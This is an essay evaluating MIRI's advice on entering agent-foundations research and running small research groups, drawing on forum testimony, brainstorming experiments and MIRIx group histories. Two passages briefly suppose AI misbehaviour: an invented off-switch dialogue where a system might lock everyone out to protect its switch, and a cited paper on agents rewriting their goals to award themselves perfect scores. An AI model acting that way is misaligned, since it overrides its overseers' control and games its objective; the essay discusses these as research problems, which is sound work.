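Nobody in this debate cites a controlled comparison. The available evidence is testimony, much of it about related questions. A controlled comparison wouldn't be hard to design. Half of a group of newcomers could spend their first month working on a problem while the other half read its literature, and a year later judges could compare their work without knowing who had done which.

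In *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, Chris Leong explained why MIRI-style research seemed much harder to enter than safety research on machine learning. MIRI did not appear to be running internships or its workshops for computer scientists, and it was publishing much less. Newcomers to machine learning have good study materials and master's and doctoral programmes, and they can submit papers for review. If they fail, they can use much of what they have learned in a well-paid industry job. Leong thought the most likely way into MIRI-style research was to save enough money to live on for 3 to 12 months, and that anyone who then failed would have few skills or credentials to use elsewhere.

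Wentworth replied that nearly all of this followed from the field being pre-paradigmatic. Because nobody knows which skills or concepts the work requires, nobody can write a syllabus or design a doctorate for it. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, but in Wentworth's words "the yields just weren't that great", at least for producing new theorists. A route that spared people from finding their own way would also fail to select those who are good at doing so. Leong answered that some of the obstacles select for people who have savings or live near San Francisco.

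Wentworth's account supports MIRI's case against studying first, because there is no syllabus to finish. But Leong is right about selection, which is a serious concern for a guide that tells strangers to start by themselves. If only people with a year's savings can afford to think from scratch for long, the explorers will be less varied than MIRI hopes.

Feedback is another problem for people who start alone. Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for new conceptual researchers, at the company Conjecture. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he says that most feedback in the field comes from asking other researchers, whom beginners usually don't know. Shimi explains in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that Refine stopped after one cohort because fully pursuing its goal would have taken more effort and because SERI MATS, another training programme, was doing well.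 Papers can't replace a colleague, but they are one of the few ways a beginner without colleagues can discover a mistake. *How I think about my research process* advises beginners who have a mentor to lean on the mentor for a first project or two and read just a few key papers.

The clearest report of harm comes from Olli Järviniemi, who has a doctorate in number theory. In *Part 2*, a short complaint about LessWrong's research culture, Järviniemi describes ideas that together gave the impression that people should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. One was Yudkowsky's remark about having figured things out with "the null string as input", meaning from nothing. Järviniemi ended up "doing nothing", or doing something only loosely related to the problem. Järviniemi changed course after joining an alignment programme and seeing that working researchers relied heavily on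 earlier work and on experiments.

Järviniemi doesn't mention the field guide, whose advice is gentler because it steers people towards simple cases. But it tells people who have no question to start explaining a solution to the whole problem, which might paralyse someone in Järviniemi's position. Advice to read first can paralyse people too. In another post, Järviniemi describes beginners who tell a friend they have started exercising, hear everything they are doing wrong, and stop. A long reading list could easily do the same to someone with a first idea about alignment.

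### Benson-Tilsen's advice in 2025

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", returned to the question in November 2025 in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. Benson-Tilsen had worked on these problems for about a decade, and says outright that the advice comes without evidence. It doesn't mention the field guide but shares much of its spirit. It tells newcomers to read Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and "not very much more", because there is no list of the right problems and nobody can get the necessary understanding from reading.

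Benson-Tilsen is more careful than MIRI about authority, and argues that people can't simply reject it because they already defer to others on many questions without noticing. They have to find those questions and start doubting the answers one at a time. They should also study what others have learned, because the field makes little progress when nobody builds on anybody else's work. Benson-Tilsen warns against a superficial independence, in which people ask "what even is alignment?" mainly to avoid hearing what someone is trying to teach them. The advice to study others' work fits awkwardly with the very short reading list, but the two are compatible if people read a few things closely and argue with them, which Benson-Tilsen's recommended exercises would make them do.

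Those exercises are rounds of Builder/Breaker, five or ten times as many as people would otherwise play. A beginner might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those along with some from the literature. Benson-Tilsen would start with complete proposals for safe AI, whereas MIRI had told beginners to follow their curiosity into small cases. Benson-Tilsen says that people who only work on components won't learn to notice "shell games", in which a plan seems to work because its difficult part keeps moving somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen is also much franker than MIRI about the drawbacks, warning that the work attracts less funding and fewer collaborators and that some readers won't be suited to it.

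In the comments, Benson-Tilsen reports suggesting to about ten people that they get a job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment entirely from scratch, write about it, and do more if they made progress. Five hours a week adds up to about six and a half 40-hour weeks a year. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know whether the plan worked for any of them. Something like it may have worked for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including Benson-Tilsen, who guesses that most people instead adopt the opinions of wherever they work and lose the motivation to continue. Benson-Tilsen would prefer to test whether someone can contribute by paying them for one to four years of original investigation, but few funders would do that for a stranger.

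## Starting and running a research group

Much of the guide explains how people who can't get funding can still do research with friends in their spare time. MIRI advises finding one or two partners, explicitly not three or more, and trying research together a few times before inviting anyone else. Two or three people can quickly agree on a direction and a way of working, and newcomers can then join something that already exists.

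The founders should also choose a schedule that suits themselves. MIRI suggests meeting weekly, fortnightly or monthly, for anything from an hour to a whole day. An invented example shows why they shouldn't try to suit everybody. If each person is free on a random half of all evenings, two people will share 1.75 free evenings a week on average and three people about 0.9, but seven people will share only about one every 18 weeks.

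Once the partners enjoy working together, they invite three to six new people to a larger meeting. They need a quiet, private room, perhaps at a university, in a library or in somebody's home, with comfortable seats and whiteboards. MIRI thinks people spend far too little on food, and tells organisers to ask what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction would be worth. If seven people meet for four hours and value their time at $20 an hour, 15% comes to $84, or $12 each. That is a sensible budget, although MIRI has no evidence for the 15% figure.

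At this meeting the group elects a president. MIRI says the president often won't do much, but somebody needs the authority to set the agenda and choose between good options. The group also sets the date of its next meeting before people leave. If one or two people can't make that date, the founders give those people's schedules more weight when planning the meeting after that. MIRI considers attendance of about 70 to 90% good enough, which means five or six people in a group of seven.

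MIRI suggests that out of a dozen meetings, no more than five, and ideally no more than three, should centre on existing material. It also suggests staying near one topic for six months or a year, with perhaps every third meeting on something else. Somebody should email everyone the questions people plan to think about. Choosing the next meeting's leader in advance also helps, because it gives that person a reason to prepare and turn up.

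### A four-hour meeting

MIRI's sample meeting alternates between small groups and short discussions with everyone. Three founders and four newcomers could fill an afternoon like this:

| Start | Activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | List questions | 15 minutes |
| 13:15, 14:20, 15:25 | Work in small groups | 45 minutes each |
| 14:00, 15:05, 16:10 | Report back | 10 minutes each |
| 14:10, 15:15, 16:20 | Break | 10 minutes each |
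| 16:30 | Eat and fix the next date | 30 minutes |

After listing their questions, people propose topics they are excited about and split up. Seven people make two pairs and a group of three, each with one founder to show the newcomers how it works. If they change groups every time, each newcomer can work with all three founders in one afternoon, although some people will have to give up their favourite topic for a while. Each person in a pair can talk for more than 20 of the 45 minutes, compared with about six if all seven stayed together.

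### Transmitter and receiver

MIRI has found that conversations go better when, in any given five minutes, mostly two people are talking. One, the transmitter, is trying to convey an idea, and the other, the receiver, is trying to understand it. MIRI thinks an explanation that four or five people can all follow is usually worse than one aimed at a single listener.

In an invented example, Nora, the transmitter, says that this is probably all wrong, but a safe AI system shouldn't mind being switched off. Sam, the receiver, restates this as the system not doing anything to stop people from using its off switch. Nora says that's close. Sam can think of two things she might mean, so he asks what the system should do if the switch's battery is running down. A system that just doesn't resist would do nothing, but one that wants people to be able to switch it off would change the battery. Nora hadn't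 considered this, and decides she wants the battery changed.

Sam writes on the whiteboard, "The system acts to keep its off switch working." After Nora agrees that this is her idea, Sam objects that the system might lock everyone out of the room in case somebody damaged the switch.

If Sam had started with criticism, he would probably have objected that an indifferent system would let the battery die, which is a good objection to an idea Nora doesn't hold. MIRI tells receivers to assume there is something interesting in what they are hearing, and to look for the intuition behind it even when the stated version has a fatal flaw. The transmitter can refuse a question that leads somewhere they don't want to go.

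Other listeners should watch for misunderstandings, including when both speakers think they agree but neither has understood the other. Ilse, who is listening, might point out that Nora wants people to be able to use the switch, while Sam's sentence is only about whether the device works. MIRI suggests that the audience speak less than 10% of the words, or under about four and a half minutes in a 45-minute session. Sometimes a listener who interrupts will end up taking over one of the two roles.

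### Experiments on brainstorming

MIRI cites no research for its two-speaker rule, but psychologists have studied a related question since the 1950s. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compare groups that talk together with the same number of people working separately, whose ideas they pool, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, all with pairs, found no difference. Only one experiment with pairs found that people produced fewer ideas together than separately.

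Diehl and Stroebe suspected that the main problem was "production blocking", meaning that people in a group have to wait while somebody else talks. They asked 60 psychology students to spend 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some talked in groups of four and some worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms, where coloured lights showed whether any of the other three people in their set was talking. Some of these students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, while others could ignore the lights.

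| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 102.67 |
| Alone | 106.00 |

Waiting cut the number of ideas by more than half, even for students who couldn't hear anyone else, so the main cause can't have been distraction by other people's ideas or fear of their judgment. The groups in one room talked for only 73% of their time, so they hadn't run out of it either. With just three sets of four students in each condition, the exact figures are unreliable, but the effect of waiting is very large. The reason for it is less clear. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, or that they relax when others are there to fill the silence.

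A research group wants good ideas rather than many ideas, and an earlier experiment in the same paper also counted good ones, based on ratings of originality and feasibility. When teenagers expected the researchers to assess them individually, four working alone produced a combined average of 13.3 good ideas, while a group of four averaged 3.

These results strongly support splitting up a group of seven. If two people talk, the other five have to wait, so the two-speaker rule works best in groups of two or three. In the experiments, pairs at best matched two people working alone.

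The experiments are much less informative about the conversation itself. The students made short, separate suggestions on a familiar subject, while Nora and Sam worked on a single idea, which would earn one point under Diehl and Stroebe's method. Neither of them had the final version before Sam asked about the battery.

In the first 15 minutes of the meeting, though, the group lists questions, which is very similar to what the students did. Diehl and Stroebe recommend developing ideas alone and then discussing and evaluating them as a group. Members could therefore write silently for five minutes before anyone reads out a question. Listeners should also keep a notepad. In a 1974 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe cite, groups of three produced more when members wrote down their own ideas instead of dictating them to one person.

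Diehl and Stroebe also provide some evidence for holding back criticism. In one experiment, students working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 when they believed judges or fellow students would evaluate them. In another, this effect appeared only when people expected to be assessed individually. In a group of two or three, everybody knows whose idea is whose, so the effect probably occurs there too.

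### Membership and norms

MIRI's advice on membership and norms, which it admits is "false in detail", has even less evidence behind it. MIRI distinguishes between full members and people who are welcome at a meeting. It advises groups to name who decides on membership and to let them decide without explaining themselves. If the group doesn't trust the people it named to do that, it should choose someone else. MIRI argues that founders are often too shy to turn people away, and that one bad choice can wreck a group. That is plausible in a group of only seven, where someone who talks over everybody will always be in one of the three conversations.

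Founders risk choosing people like themselves without noticing. MIRI tells them to trust their instincts about who fits the group's "vibe", and a person who asks irritating but useful questions could easily fail that test. Someone they misjudge can't correct the mistake without knowing what it was. These risks are inferred from MIRI's rule, not discussed by MIRI, but they are serious for a field that is supposed to consist of explorers with different assumptions. MIRI suggests requiring several recommendations or an interview, partly so that the process feels fairer. Recommendations might make the group more insular, since members will mostly recommend their friends. It would be better if those choosing members wrote down their reasons, even privately, and looked for a pattern after a year.

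MIRI also wants groups to ask more of members over time and reward them for it, as a martial arts academy does with its belts. A newcomer might read a paper, give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting, and set the agenda at about their fifth. MIRI argues that groups that ask nothing of their members get no loyalty from them. Members also learn a lot from preparing a talk.

The comparison with martial arts has a weakness that MIRI doesn't mention. A yellow belt can correct a white belt's kick because people know what a good kick looks like. Nobody has comparable knowledge of agent foundations, so a rank earned by attending and giving talks is weak evidence that someone's ideas are right. Such ranks also fit badly with MIRI's advice to throw out "the whole question of authority". We can also infer a risk that people who have put a lot into the group will find it hard to admit that its project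 is failing. Groups can reduce both risks by rewarding members with responsibility for meetings, but not with extra say over whose argument is correct.

MIRI warns that newcomers flounder if they can't see how the group does things, whereas a visible routine lets them judge whether they would fit in. But experienced members will leave if they can never change the routine, so they should gradually get more control over it. MIRI also prefers that groups add new people one or two at a time. Founders can still invite up to six to the first large meeting, as long as they treat them as visitors.

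Finally, MIRI says that any behaviour nobody challenges becomes normal. Groups should decide in advance whether members may interrupt or go off topic, and they should openly support anyone who challenges a rule-breaker, so that no one following the rules is alone in a conflict with someone breaking them. This protects quieter members. The risk, again an inference, is that a group used to siding against rule-breakers will treat an unwelcome argument as rule-breaking. MIRI wants a "culture of disagreement", so the rules should cover behaviour and leave members free to reach any conclusion.

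### What happened in practice

The most detailed account from an organiser is a comment under MIRI's guide by someone who ran AI safety meetups in Paris. In January 2019, two months before the guide appeared, they held a session on a paper about training AI systems from human preferences. The participants included an economics PhD candidate, someone with a PhD in computer science, and a teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads. None of them could explain the basic structure of reinforcement learning, and the organiser ended up delivering a monologue to hungry people. So the organiser asked what they would do if they were the only alignment researcher on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. The teenager picked up a marker and started calculating the probability that their contribution would help. The organiser called it the most interesting discussion of 2019.

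This is a good example of how a real question can make a meeting livelier, but the organiser doesn't report any research that came out of it. It could also be an argument for more preparation, since the original session failed because the participants lacked the background. Enthusiasm is also weak evidence that a meeting was productive. Stroebe and Diehl, in a later review of brainstorming research, say that people continue to believe in group discussion partly because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

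Another commenter, from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which studies consciousness, recommended keeping references and discussions in a chat system like Slack because shared documents were much less useful. QRI had also found that groups work better when all members talk to one another roughly equally, so it regularly scheduled one-on-one conversations. In a group of seven, each member would have six conversations per round. At half an hour each, that would take three hours, which seems reasonable every month or two but excessive every week.

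The strongest evidence comes from the MIRIx groups. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant describes meeting Abram Demski at a local LessWrong meetup and discovering that Demski was almost the only other person working on the same problem, which Garrabrant calls very lucky. In April 2014 they started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles, to study an idea they later gave up on. That August they visited MIRI, where the probability of a distant digit of pi came up in conversation. Garrabrant then proposed the Benford test as a project for the group, which thought about it for six months and repeatedly failed to solve it.

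In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the Benford test, and became a MIRI contractor to turn it into a paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) lists six authors for the paper, including Demski, and according to a later update, the AGI-16 conference accepted the paper. So the paper came out of the Los Angeles group, although Garrabrant credits the group with working on the problem rather than solving it.

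Garrabrant also had the central idea of logical induction alone, while walking to work at MIRI in February 2016. Garrabrant told everyone at the office, and a colleague called Jessica suggested using continuity. The two proved the main result that day. This fits Diehl and Stroebe's advice to have ideas alone and develop them together, though it is only one researcher's history.

Most days in Los Angeles were less productive. *The Bayes Score Meliorizer* describes another algorithm the group came up with at a meeting. The members were excited for a while, then realised it did little better than the one they already had. They wrote it up anyway in case somebody wanted to take it further.

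A group in Canberra also produced research. Everitt, Leike and Hutter trace their 2015 paper, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, to a MIRIx workshop there. They studied embedded agents that make a series of choices and treat them as evidence about the world. Such an agent can count either only its next action or its whole plan as evidence, and the two approaches sometimes lead to different choices. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also credit a MIRIx workshop for their 2016 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which considers agents that can rewrite their own goals, such as a chess program that finds a command for giving itself a perfect score forever. They proved that such an agent has no reason to make such a change if it foresees the effect on its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals.

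These are real results, but neither city is a good model for a group of beginners. Garrabrant and Demski were already working on their problem when they met. Everyone who wrote the Canberra papers was at the Australian National University, including Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, also hosted a MIRIx workshop, whose participants included Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Toby Ord.

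MIRI lists 15 MIRIx groups, from Kagoshima to Zagreb, and now describes the programme as "discontinued as of 2024". The list doesn't include how long each group lasted or what it achieved, so readers can't work out a success rate from it. MIRI had also hoped to find people to hire through the groups, and this clearly worked in Los Angeles.

Some of the groups may still meet under other names. The EA Forum's *All Groups* page lists AI safety groups at UCLA and USC, both in Los Angeles, but doesn't connect either with MIRIx.
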